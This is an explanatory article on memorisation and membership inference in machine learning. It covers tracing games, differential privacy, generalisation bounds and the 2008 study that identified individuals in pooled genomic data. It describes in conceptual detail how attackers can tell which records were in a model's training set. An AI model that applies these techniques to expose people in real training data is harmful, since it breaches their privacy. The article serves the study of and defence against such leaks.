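# Memorisation in learning algorithms: identifying training examples from a trained model, and what this says about generalisation

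## What a learner is asked to do, and four meanings of "memorise"

In machine learning, a model memorises when it retains information about individual training examples. This matters for privacy because training data can include medical records and private messages. It also matters for theory. Statisticians traditionally saw memorisation as a failure to find the pattern behind the examples, yet modern neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. Theorists disagree about whether accurate learning requires memorisation or just tends to accompany it, and the answer depends a good deal on what "memorise" and "do well" mean.

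A learning algorithm, or learner, takes a training set of n examples and returns a model. For the mathematics, the model is just a list of d numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function f(θ, z) measures how badly the parameters θ do on an example z, so lower is better. The examples come independently from a single probability distribution, which the learner does not know. Two averages of the loss then matter:

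- The population risk F(θ) is the expected loss of θ on a fresh example from the distribution.
- The empirical risk, or training loss, is the average loss of θ on the n training examples.

The learner's task is to make the population risk small. Computing this risk requires the data distribution, which the learner does not have, so it has to use the training loss.

### The gap and the excess

Two ways to score the result are common. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training loss, so it measures how much the training loss understates the population risk. The excess risk, written α, is the population risk minus the lowest population risk that any allowed model achieves, so it measures how much better the learner could have done.

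A simple case shows how much these can differ. It is the one-dimensional version of a problem that Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) use in the proofs of *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. The model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, each example z is either +1 or −1, and the loss is −θz. Suppose z is +1 with probability 0.6. The mean of z is then 0.2, the population risk is −0.2θ, and the best model is θ = 1, with a risk of −0.2.

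Suppose that a training set of ten examples contains seven +1s and three −1s. A learner that minimises the training loss picks θ = 1, which has a training loss of −0.4 and a population risk of −0.2. Its excess risk is zero because no model has a lower population risk, but it still has a gap of 0.2 because its training loss is lower than its population risk. Another learner ignores the data and always returns θ = 0. Its training loss and population risk are both zero whatever the examples are, so it has no gap. Its excess risk is 0.2, and picking θ = 1 or θ = −1 by a coin toss would do just as well on average.

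A small gap keeps the excess risk low if the model also fits the training set nearly as well as possible. In expectation, the excess risk is at most the gap plus the amount by which the model's training loss exceeds the lowest training loss available. This holds because the best model for the population is also one of the candidates during training, so the lowest training loss is on average no higher than the lowest population risk. The learner that ignores its data has a small gap, but its training loss is well above the lowest available.

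Large gaps also occur in models that people are happy to use. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, observed that deep learning models typically reach 95–100% accuracy on their training data, even on tasks where their test accuracy is only 50–80%. Whether such a model "generalises" depends on which score one uses, and much of the disagreement about memorisation comes from people using different scores.

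### Stochastic convex optimisation

Most of the memorisation theorems below concern stochastic convex optimisation (SCO), which is the learning problem just described with three restrictions.

The loss is convex in θ, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A search therefore can't get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. The loss is also Lipschitz, which limits its steepness. With the usual scaling, moving θ by some distance changes the loss by at most that distance. The parameter set is bounded and is usually the unit ball, meaning all lists of d numbers whose length as a vector is at most 1. A proper learner always returns a point in the parameter set, while an improper one may return a point outside it.

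An accurate learner, or α-learner, has excess risk at most α on every data distribution, so a learner that does well only on the distributions it is likely to meet does not qualify. Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization*, require this bound to hold on average over training sets, while Attias and colleagues require it to hold with high probability. The sample complexity is the smallest number of training examples, n, that allows a given α, and in SCO it is of order 1/α². Ignoring constants, an excess risk of 0.1 takes about a hundred examples and 0.01 takes about ten thousand.

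Surprisingly, that figure does not depend on the dimension d. The reason can be seen in one method that reaches the rate, which adds a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the training loss and minimises the sum. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as a bowl of fixed shape, so its minimum does not move much when one example changes. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) gives a version in which replacing one of the n examples changes the resulting model's loss on any point by at most 4/(λn), which caps the expected gap at the same order. The penalty also pulls the model away from the best fit to the training data, which adds an error of order λ. Choosing λ = 1/√n makes both the gap and this error of order 1/√n, and an excess risk of 1/√n corresponds to a sample complexity of 1/α². If the loss is already strongly convex,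 no penalty is necessary, and the sample complexity drops to order 1/α.

Minimising the training loss without the penalty can produce a model that does much worse on fresh examples than on the training set. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives a problem that uses a huge collection of nearly unrelated directions in d-dimensional space. Each example consists of a random half of these directions. A model that points exactly along one of the directions has loss 1 on examples that contain it and 1/2, the lowest possible, on the rest. With at most d/6 training examples, there is probably some direction that none of them contains. A model pointing that way has a training loss of 1/2, but half of all fresh examples contain the direction, so its population risk is 3/4, while the best possible is 1/2.

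Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, constructed a problem with d = 6n in which, at least half the time, only one model minimises the training loss, and its excess risk stays above a fixed constant however large n is. Every model whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum also fails. This answers the possible objection that other models fit Feldman's training set equally well and generalise well.

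Theorists use SCO as a model of gradient-based training largely because it has this mixture of good methods and bad minimisers. Neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so some parameter settings fit the data but predict badly, yet gradient methods tend to find settings that predict well. SCO has the same features in a form simple enough for proofs. Stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss on a few examples, achieves the optimal rate in SCO. Voitovych and colleagues call SCO an "ideal testbed" for these reasons and because it has provable methods for limiting memorisation.

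The obvious complaint is that the loss of a neural network is not convex. Even so, convex theory has turned out to describe some aspects of training surprisingly well:

- Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that a bound for convex problems reproduces the shape of the loss curve of a language model with 210 million parameters, including a sudden drop when the step size shrinks near the end.
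- Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, used formulas of the same kind to predict losses for training runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger.
- *ScheduleFree+* (2026) includes a run of a two-billion-parameter model in which the loss follows the inverse-square-root curve of convex theory over the last three quarters of training.

These results describe how fast the loss falls. Bu and colleagues also estimate the constants in their formulas from training runs, because the quantities in the convex theorem are hard to calculate for a real network. The results make SCO a reasonable place to look for theorems about memorisation, but they don't guarantee that those theorems carry over to neural networks, because they don't measure what a trained network reveals about its examples.

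### Differential privacy

The standard mathematical protection against revealing training examples is differential privacy. A randomised learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example, and every set E of possible outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Intuitively, even someone who knows every training example but one cannot reliably work out the remaining one from the model. Voitovych and colleagues use ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/n² as typical values. With these values, swapping one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105 and then add at most δ, which is tiny for large n.

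The learner that always returns θ = 0 is perfectly private, with ε = δ = 0, so privacy alone is easy to achieve. Combining it with low excess risk is harder. Feldman's 2019 paper cites experiments from 2017 by Papernot and colleagues on two sets of digit images. Private training reached 98% test accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The same models trained without privacy reached 99.2% and 92.8%. Feldman remarks that private training leaves a remarkably small difference between training and test error. The private models therefore had a smaller generalisation gap but lower accuracy, much as in the one-dimensional example, though they were far more useful than the models in that example.

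### Four things called memorisation

Researchers use "memorise" in at least four senses, and results about one of them often do not transfer to the others.

**Label memorisation** means fitting a label that the other data could not predict. For example, an image classifier memorises a label if it names the bird in an odd photograph correctly only because that photograph, with its label, was in the training set. Feldman's 2019 paper measures this as the probability that the model gets the label right after training with the example, minus the same probability after training without it. The average of this difference over the training set equals the generalisation gap in expectation, so label memorisation is related to the gap but not directly to the excess risk. The definition applies only to labelled examples, and the examples in a stochastic convex optimisation (SCO) problem may not have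 labels.

**Reproducing training text.** A language model memorises in this sense if, given a few lines of a novel, it continues with the next lines word for word. According to *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025), this has become the most popular notion of memorisation for large language models, which would cost far too much to retrain without each example in turn.

However, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a string does not prove that a model memorised it, because a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, accept the concern but think the conclusion is too strong. They propose running the same test on comparable text that the model never trained on. For continuations of ten tokens (a token is a word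 or a piece of one), the model OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% on newer passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation could therefore be ordinary predictability. With fifty tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so the model reproduced far fewer passages, but each was much better evidence of memorisation.

The same comparison shows that a model can memorise text without being likely to output it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the control. They removed the control's quotations from older works. Passages covering 68.5% of the novel had a higher probability under the model than anything left in the control, but only 12.3% of the novel would almost certainly come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

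**Storing many bits about the data.** A model memorises in this sense if its parameters encode somebody's phone number, whether or not any prompt brings it out. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2021) measures how much access to the model reduces an observer's uncertainty about the training set, when the observer already knows the data distribution. This excludes what the model has learnt about the distribution and counts only what it holds about the particular examples. Morris and colleagues estimated how much models can store in this way by training them on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter.

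**Letting an observer tell members from non-members.** A model that predicts a disease memorises in this sense if someone who already has a patient's record can tell from the model whether that record was in the training set. Applied researchers call this membership inference, and theorists call it tracing. The observer, or tracer, must recognise training examples while rarely mistaking new examples for them.

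Tracing requires less of a model than reproduction does, because the tracer already has the example and only needs to decide whether it was in the training set. If a model reproduces a passage far more readily than comparable new text, that is also evidence of membership, but a tracer can sometimes identify training examples even when the model can't reproduce any of them. Tracing also differs from counting the bits a model stores about its training data. Attias and colleagues point out that a learner could store a single example in full, which may take a number of bits proportional to d, and reveal nothing about the other n − 1. It would have memorised a lot as measured in bits, but a tracer would identify only one training example.

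Attias and colleagues, and Voitovych and colleagues, ask whether accurate learning requires memorisation in the sense of tracing. From here on, "memorisation" without a qualifier means tracing. The important comparison is between m, the number of training examples that a tracer correctly identifies, and n.

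## The recall game: how tracing is defined and how a tracer works

A tracer has to recognise training examples while rarely mistaking fresh examples for them. Attias and colleagues define this requirement precisely with a game between a learner and a tracer (the adversary), which they call the recall game.

### One round of the game

The learner first receives n training examples Z₁, …, Zₙ from a distribution D and returns a model θ̂. The model and the training set then stay fixed for n rounds, one for each training example. Round i has three steps:

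1. A fresh example comes from D, independently of the model and of Zᵢ.
2. A fair coin decides whether the adversary gets the training example Zᵢ or the fresh one.
3. The adversary receives the model, that one example and a full description of D. It answers 1 for "in the training set" or 0 for "not in the training set".

The adversary does not see the coin, the other example of the pair or the rest of the training set. It also can't use its earlier answers, because each answer must depend only on the three inputs.

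Both examples come from the same distribution, so a tracer cannot tell from the example alone which one it was given. Without the model, it would guess the coin flip correctly with probability 1/2, whatever its strategy. Any advantage over that must come from information the model retains about Zᵢ.

The adversary needs D to distinguish examples that the model fits because it trained on them from examples that it fits because they are typical. Knowing D exactly makes this adversary stronger than most real attackers, who would have to estimate D from other data. If this adversary fails, weaker attackers fail too, but if it succeeds, a real attacker still may not.

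### Soundness and recall

Attias and colleagues judge the adversary by two conditions. It is ξ-sound if the probability that it answers 1 for at least one of the n fresh examples is at most ξ. It certifies the recall of m examples if, with at least constant probability, it answers 1 for m or more of the n training examples. "Constant" here means that the probability does not shrink towards zero as the problem grows, except possibly by logarithmic factors.

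Both conditions refer to all n training examples and all n fresh ones, regardless of the coin flips. Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, make this explicit by having the adversary guess twice in each round, once for each example of the pair, so a full run has 2n guesses.

An adversary can trivially meet either condition alone without using the model. If it always answers 1, it recalls all n training examples but also falsely accuses every fresh one, and if it always answers 0, it makes no false accusations but recalls no training examples.

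Scoring the adversary instead by how often it guesses the coin correctly would hide some serious leaks. Suppose an adversary recognises 1% of the training examples with certainty and answers 0 to everything else. It guesses the coin correctly 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance, even though the model completely reveals the membership of the people behind that 1%. Soundness and recall measure the two kinds of error separately, so this adversary counts as perfectly sound with a recall of n/100.

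### The dummy adversary

An adversary that knows nothing can still meet both conditions if the "constant probability" of recall is small enough. Sefidgaran and colleagues therefore give that probability its own symbol, q. An adversary (m, q, ξ)-traces the data if it is ξ-sound and recalls at least m training examples with probability at least q. They then describe a "dummy" adversary that never looks at the example.

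The simplest dummy makes one random choice for the whole run. With probability ξ it accuses everything, and otherwise it accuses nothing. It is ξ-sound because it makes false accusations only in the runs where it accuses everything, and in those runs it also recalls all n training examples. With ξ = 0.05, it "identifies" the entire training set in one run out of twenty. The dummy has no memory, but it can make the same choice in every round by basing it on the model, for instance on the last decimal places of one parameter.

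Sefidgaran and colleagues show that a dummy of this kind succeeds whenever ξ ≥ q. No adversary that ignores the example can do better, because it is as likely to accuse at least one fresh example as at least one training example. A tracer is therefore interesting only if q is larger than ξ. In their restatement of the main tracing result of Attias and colleagues, q is 1/3 while ξ can be arbitrarily small.

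### Per-example and whole-run guarantees

Voitovych and colleagues use a slightly different definition, modelled on a statistical hypothesis test. Their tracer gives each example a score φ(θ̂, z), which is meant to be higher for training examples, and accuses the example if the score reaches a threshold λ. The null hypothesis is that the example is fresh. A learner is (ξ, m)-traceable if some tracer and threshold satisfy two conditions:

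- The probability of accusing one fresh example is at most ξ.
- The expected number of training examples accused is at least m.

The second condition is the same as accusing a randomly chosen training example with probability at least m/n.

| Definition | False accusations | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attias and colleagues | At most ξ for the whole run of n fresh examples | At least m, with constant probability |
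| Sefidgaran and colleagues | At most ξ for the whole run of n fresh examples | At least m, with probability at least q |
| Voitovych and colleagues | At most ξ for each fresh example | At least m on average |

The same ξ therefore means different things under the two definitions. With n = 100, a tracer with a per-example rate of 0.05 accuses five fresh examples per run on average. If its errors were independent, only 0.6% of runs would contain no false accusation. Under the whole-run definition, ξ = 0.05 means that 95% of runs contain none.

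The union bound converts a per-example guarantee into a whole-run guarantee. It states that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. A per-example rate of ξ/n therefore keeps the whole-run rate to at most n × ξ/n = ξ. For ξ = 0.05 and n = 100, the per-example rate is 0.0005.

That is a hundredfold reduction, but it often has little effect on how many training examples the tracer identifies. If the scores of fresh examples follow a bell curve, a rate of 0.05 puts the threshold about 1.6 standard deviations above their mean, and a rate of 0.0005 puts it about 3.3 above. The stricter threshold is only about twice as far from the mean, so a tracer whose scores separate training examples well from fresh ones still identifies almost as many.

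The two kinds of recall are related. A tracer that recalls at least m examples with probability q recalls at least qm on average. Conversely, a tracer that recalls m on average must recall at least m/2 with probability at least m/(2n). Otherwise the average would be below m even if the tracer recalled all n examples in every run that reached m/2. An average recall of 50 out of 100 thus guarantees a recall of at least 25 in at least a quarter of runs. The guarantee is weak if m is a tiny fraction of n, because the average could come from a few runs with high recall. Accusing each example at random with probability ξ gives an expected recall of ξn, or 5 out of 100 at ξ = 0.05, so m is meaningful only if it is well above this baseline.

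Voitovych and colleagues define a tracer's strategy as a score together with a distribution, so a learner is traceable if the tracer succeeds on at least one distribution. *The Dynamics of Memorization in Deep Learning* (Dziugaite, 2025) uses the same definition. A hospital that uses a traceable learner can't conclude that its own model reveals which patients were in the training data, because that data may come from a different distribution. The claim that a learner is *not* traceable is much stronger, since it covers every distribution and every tracer.

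### A tracer for an average

A simple learner shows where the signal comes from. Each example is a list of d numbers, each independently +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, so every example has length 1 as a vector. The learner returns the average of its n training examples.

Averaging works well for some problems. Yueksel (2026) notes in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that the average of the training examples minimises the training loss when the loss is −⟨θ, z⟩ + ½‖θ‖². The inner product ⟨θ, z⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. With n training examples, the average has an excess risk of at most 1/(2n), even if the entries of z have unequal chances of being positive or negative, as long as they are independent.

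The tracer's score is the inner product of the model and the example, ⟨θ̂, z⟩. Because the model is an average, the score is an average too:

⟨θ̂, z⟩ = (1/n) · (⟨Z₁, z⟩ + ⟨Z₂, z⟩ + … + ⟨Zₙ, z⟩).

For a fresh example, each term in the brackets is a sum of d numbers that are +1/d or −1/d at random. Each sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. Averaging n of them gives a score with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(nd).

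For a training example Zᵢ, one of the terms is the inner product of Zᵢ with itself, which is exactly 1. That term adds 1/n to the score. The other n − 1 terms behave as before, so the score has mean 1/n and a standard deviation of about 1/√(nd). The distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, is

(1/n) ÷ (1/√(nd)) = √(d/n).

A natural threshold is 1/(2n), halfway between the means. With n = 100, the results for two values of d are as follows.

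| | d = 10,000 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of a training example | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mean score of a fresh example | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of both | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Distance from each mean to the threshold | 5 standard deviations | 0.5 standard deviations |
| Training examples accused | Almost all | About 69% |
| Fresh examples accused | Fewer than 1 in 250,000 | About 31% |

For d = 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, limits the per-example false-positive rate to e^(−d/(8n)) = e^(−12.5), or about 0.0000037. By the union bound, the probability of any false positive in a run of 100 examples is below 0.0004. The same argument limits the misses, so the tracer identifies all 100 training examples in more than 99.9% of runs, which satisfies all three definitions of tracing.

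For d = 100, the halfway threshold is useless, and raising it helps only a little. If the threshold is set so that the tracer accuses 5% of fresh examples, the tracer catches about 26 of the 100 training examples. If it is strict enough for a 5% error rate over the whole run, the tracer catches about one. Tracing therefore fails by Attias and colleagues' definition, but some information still leaks, because 26 is well above the 5 that random accusation would catch.

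Dimension matters because two random vectors are almost perpendicular when d is large. The typical inner product of two different examples is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions and 0.1 in 100 dimensions. When d is large, the other 99 examples barely affect the contribution of the one the tracer is testing for. The Hoeffding and union bounds together show that d ≥ 8n · ln(n/ξ) is enough for ξ-soundness with the halfway threshold. For n = 100 and ξ = 0.05, that is about 6,100 dimensions.

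Yueksel analyses a version of this test in which the observer sees only the difference between the model's losses on the two examples of a pair. The result depends on the dimension d in the same way. When d is at least of order n, each pair reveals a constant fraction of a bit about which example the learner used. When d is much smaller than n, the ratio of the squared signal to the noise variance is only of order d/n.

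The learner performs equally well in both columns of the table. With the loss above, the expected generalisation gap is 1/n = 0.01 and the expected excess risk is 1/(2n) = 0.005, whatever the dimension. The tracer nevertheless identifies almost all the training examples in one case and almost none in the other, because the scores contain different amounts of noise even though a training example's average contribution to its own score is the same.

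The tracer also needs to know the distribution. Suppose that each entry is positive with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, and d is still 10,000. All examples now share a direction, which the model also picks up. A fresh example has an average score of 0.04, eight times the threshold of 0.005, so the tracer accuses almost every example. It can avoid this by subtracting the distribution's mean from both the model and the example before taking the inner product. The average scores are then 0.0096 for training examples and 0 for fresh ones, and the distance between them is again about ten standard deviations.

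### Tracing people in pooled DNA

Geneticists discovered in 2008 that they had been publishing averages of this kind. A genome-wide association study looks for genetic variants linked to a disease by comparing people at hundreds of thousands of single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), positions in the genome where one letter commonly differs between people. Many studies kept individual genotypes private but published the frequency of a variant at each SNP among all participants. In terms of the averaging example, the participants are the training examples, the SNPs are the dimensions and the list of frequencies is the model.

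Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, came to the problem largely from forensics, where investigators want to know whether a particular person's DNA is in a mixed sample. Their test compares three numbers at each SNP. Y is the frequency of the variant in the person, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies of most of the genome. M is its frequency in the mixture, and Pop is its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The score for that SNP is

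|Y − Pop| − |Y − M|,

which is positive when the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. The test averages this over all SNPs and divides by the standard error.

A single SNP provides almost no evidence of whether someone is in a pool. If a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the population, a person with two copies raises the expected frequency in a pool of 100 people to 0.505, while chance variation among the other 99 typically shifts it by about 0.035 in either direction. But the person shifts the pool's frequencies slightly towards their own genotype at every SNP where they differ from the population, and these shifts add up over tens of thousands of SNPs.

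In simulations based on the genotypes of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues found that 25,000 SNPs were enough to detect someone who made up 1% of a mixture, with a p-value below one in a million. With all of the roughly 500,000 SNPs, they could detect someone who made up 0.1%. They warn that such small p-values are not completely accurate. These results used 250 and 500 SNPs per person in the mixture, whereas the averaging example worked well with 100. Real data are less favourable than that example because measurements are noisy and neighbouring SNPs are correlated.

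They then mixed real DNA in the laboratory. Some pools contained 41 or 47 people, and others added 184 more people to such a group. Each experiment tested 86 people, only some of whom had contributed DNA. In all the pools of more than 40 people, the test correctly identified every contributor among the people tested, with no false positives. It separated contributors from non-contributors just as well with only 50,000 SNPs.

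This is strong evidence that the signal exists, but weaker evidence about the false-positive rate. An experiment with only about forty outsiders could produce no false positives even if the true rate were several per cent. A tracer with that error rate would be useless for searching a large database, where nearly everyone is an outsider.

The mixtures of two people did produce false positives, all of them relatives of the contributors. This is a general limitation of soundness, which protects only fresh, independent examples. In the averaging example with d = 10,000, an example that agrees with a training example in 90% of its entries has an average score of 0.008, well above the threshold, so the tracer would nearly always accuse it. With genetic data, a tracer can therefore detect someone's participation in a study from a parent's DNA.

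Homer and colleagues tested simulated and laboratory mixtures, and inferred that published study frequencies would not hide participants either. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, closed public access to the aggregate frequencies from studies they had funded. *Public Access to Genome-Wide Data* (Church, Heeney and colleagues, 2009) collects five responses to the closure. Some critics thought the closure came too late to save public trust, while others thought it an overreaction to a tiny practical risk.

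Later analysis narrowed the conditions under which the test works. Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, studied an idealised best case. Bruce Weir, a contributor to the collection, summarises their result as showing that the test needs many SNPs, a small sample or both, which matches the √(d/n) of the averaging example. Correlation between SNPs weakens the test. Weir also describes work by Braun and colleagues, who found that the original test rarely misidentified outsiders as participants but could miss many actual participants. Its performance depended on how well the reference population matched the study and on the relative sizes of the two samples. Weir still thought the numerical results supported restricting access.

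The contributors disagreed more about how much harm the test could do. The attacker must already have the person's genotype, but taking part can itself be sensitive, since belonging to a group of patients reveals a diagnosis. Martin Bobrow argued that the risk was limited as long as named genetic data were kept from people who might misuse them, and he wanted clear legal penalties for re-identifying participants. Catherine Heeney and four co-authors were less optimistic, because private companies were already collecting such data and outsiders could combine them with other public records. They thought researchers could not realistically promise participants absolute confidentiality. George Church, whose Personal Genome Project asks participants to consent to full disclosure, proposed that researchers stop promising anonymity and check that volunteers understand the risk before letting them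 join.

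## The view that tracing is a symptom of overfitting

Tracing is usually explained by overfitting. An overfitted model has a much lower loss on its training examples than on fresh ones, so an observer can recognise a training example by its low loss. A large generalisation gap does help a tracer, and a model that reveals little about its training set must have a small gap. But tracing can also work when the gap is small, so closing the gap with more data or a stronger penalty on complicated models doesn't necessarily protect the people in the training set.

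### An attack as strong as the gap

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) made the connection between tracing and overfitting exact. It uses a single round of the recall game and scores the attacker by its advantage, which is the probability that it classifies a training example as being from the training set, minus the probability that it classifies a fresh example that way. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and perfect tracing 1.

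Their simplest attacker only needs the loss to lie between 0 and some maximum B. It looks up the model's loss on the example and answers "member" with probability 1 − loss/B, so it always accuses an example with zero loss and never accuses one with loss B. On average, it accuses a training example with probability 1 − (expected training loss)/B and a fresh one with probability 1 − (expected population risk)/B. Subtracting the second from the first gives

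advantage = (expected population risk − expected training loss)/B = expected gap/B.

This holds for every learner and every distribution. For a classifier whose loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B = 1 and the attacker accuses every example that the model classifies correctly. The attacker's advantage is the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. If a classifier has 100% accuracy on its training images and 70% on fresh ones, anyone who can check its answers has an advantage of 0.3.

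An attacker who knows more about the errors can do better. Suppose a model predicts a number and its errors follow a bell curve, with a smaller standard deviation on training examples than on fresh ones. The best rule is to guess that an example was in the training set if its error is closer to zero than the point where the two curves cross. Yeom and colleagues show that the advantage depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. It is zero if they are equal, about 0.32 if fresh errors are twice as spread out, and close to 1 if the ratio is very large.

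### What the attacks achieved on real data

Yeom and colleagues tried this threshold attack on linear regression, decision trees and image classifiers. The regression and tree models used gene-expression data from rats, records of 4,819 patients taking the drug warfarin, and film ratings from Netflix. An attacker who knew both standard deviations did about as well as the formula predicts. One who knew only the training error did much better than predicted, because the training errors had a much higher peak at zero than a bell curve would.

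For the image classifiers, the attacker queried the model once per image and compared the loss on that image with the average training loss, which developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues compared this with an earlier attack by Shokri and colleagues (2017), which trains hundreds of imitation models to learn how a model's outputs differ between training examples and other examples. Half of the images used to test the attacks were training examples, so guessing would give a precision (the share of images identified as training examples that really were) of 0.5. Both attacks identified over 99% of the training examples. The last column is calculated from these figures.

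| Images | Precision of the one-query attack | Precision of Shokri and colleagues' attack | Fresh images that the one-query attack accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.505 | 0.517 | 97–98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.694 | 0.72–0.74 | about 44% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.874 | over 0.99 | about 14% |

Across the experiments, models that overfitted more were easier to attack, as the theory predicts. *Quantifying Membership Inference Vulnerability via Generalization Gap and Other Model Metrics* (2020) also supports this view. It derives the best possible attack for someone who knows little more than a model's training and test accuracy, and reports that this attack is very often about as accurate as that of Shokri and colleagues.

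The last column of the table shows how far these attacks are from sound tracing, though. Even on CIFAR-100, the one-query attack wrongly identifies about one in seven fresh images as training examples. The attack shows that the model leaks membership on average, but its result for any particular example is weak evidence that the example was in the training set.

The experiments also do not show whether overfitting causes the leak or only tends to occur with it. *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization* (2022) used causal models to test explanations for six attacks on neural networks, and rejected 7 of 18 causes proposed in earlier work. In its analysis, both generalisation and the accuracy of the attacks depend on bias (roughly, the systematic error in a model's predictions) and variance (roughly, how much the predictions change with the training set). Defences based on regularisation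 (penalties and similar methods that limit overfitting) weakened some of the causes but did not remove them completely.

### Counting the bits that a model reveals

The attack of Yeom and colleagues uses a large generalisation gap to infer membership. In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) prove that if a model reveals little about membership in total, through all possible leaks, its generalisation gap must be small.

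Their set-up uses n pairs of candidates, all drawn independently from the data distribution. For each pair, a fair coin flip determines which candidate goes into the training set, and the result is a hidden bit. The other candidate, called a ghost, serves as a fresh example. The learner trains on the n selected candidates. An observer then sees the model and all 2n candidates and tries to work out the hidden bits.

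The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is the amount by which seeing the model reduces this observer's uncertainty about the bits. Writing U for the n hidden bits and Z̃ for the candidates, it is

CMI = I(θ̂; U | Z̃).

The observer begins with n bits of uncertainty, one for each coin, so the CMI lies between 0 and n bits. A learner that ignores its data has a CMI of 0, and one that publishes its whole training set has a CMI of n bits.

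A model that stores one example in full and nothing about the others adds only one bit, because the observer already has both candidates in the pair and finds out only which one the learner used. Ordinary mutual information, which is measured directly between the model and the training set, can be infinite in the same situation because a single real number can have infinitely many digits.

Steinke and Zakynthinou give an example in which numbers at or above an unknown cut-off have label 1, the rest have label 0, and the learner returns the smallest training example with label 1. Because the output is an exact copy of a training example, the ordinary mutual information is infinite for a continuous distribution, but the CMI is less than two bits. With probability 1/2 the output is the smallest candidate with label 1, which reveals one hidden bit. With probability 1/4 it is typically the next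 smallest, which reveals two bits because it also shows that the smallest was not in the training set. Continuing in this way gives an average of at most 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + … = 2.

### Why a small leak means a small gap

For a loss between 0 and 1, the guarantee is

gap ≤ √(2 · CMI/n).

The proof compares the real hidden bits with fake ones. Let T be the model's average loss on the n ghosts minus its average loss on the n training examples. The ghosts are fresh examples, so the expected value of T is the expected generalisation gap. Now flip n new coins that have nothing to do with the model, and let them decide which candidate in each pair counts as the ghost. Call the result T′. Each pair contributes a loss difference of at most 1 with a random sign, so T′ averages zero and its typical size is at most 1/√n. The real T can have a large average only if the real bits are statistically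 linked to the model, and the CMI measures the strength of that link. For every t > 0,

t · gap ≤ CMI + ln E[e^(tT′)] ≤ CMI + t²/(2n).

The first inequality is the standard Donsker–Varadhan formula, which limits how much an average can change between two distributions. The second is Hoeffding's bound for random signs. Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2n · CMI) gives the result. CMI is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

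For example, if a model has 10,000 training examples and reveals 100 bits about them, its expected gap is at most 0.12. The guarantee is better for models that fit their training data perfectly. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that the expected population risk is at most twice the expected training loss plus 3 · CMI/n, which gives 0.021 in this example if the training loss is zero.

The inequality also implies that a gap of g requires a CMI of at least ng²/2 nats. A classifier with 50,000 training images and a gap of 0.3 must therefore reveal at least 3,200 bits about which images it trained on, whatever its architecture.

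These guarantees hold on average over training runs, so a low CMI does not rule out severe overfitting in an occasional run. Steinke and Zakynthinou give the example of a learner that returns a fixed model in 99% of runs and overfits completely in the other 1%. Its CMI would be only about n/100.

### Privacy implies generalisation

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one example, so it should also limit the gap. The simple attacker gives a very short proof. Yeom and colleagues show that no attacker has an advantage above e^ε − 1 against an ε-differentially private learner (one with δ = 0). Their own attacker has an advantage of gap/B, so

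gap ≤ B(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and B = 1, the gap is at most 0.105. Steinke and Zakynthinou's CMI bound gives nearly the same limit of ε, or 0.1, because the CMI of such a learner is at most ε²n/2 nats. Learners with a positive δ also have bounded CMI. These results are consistent with the small difference between training and test error that Feldman noticed in privately trained digit classifiers. However, they limit only the gap, and a private learner can still have a high excess risk.

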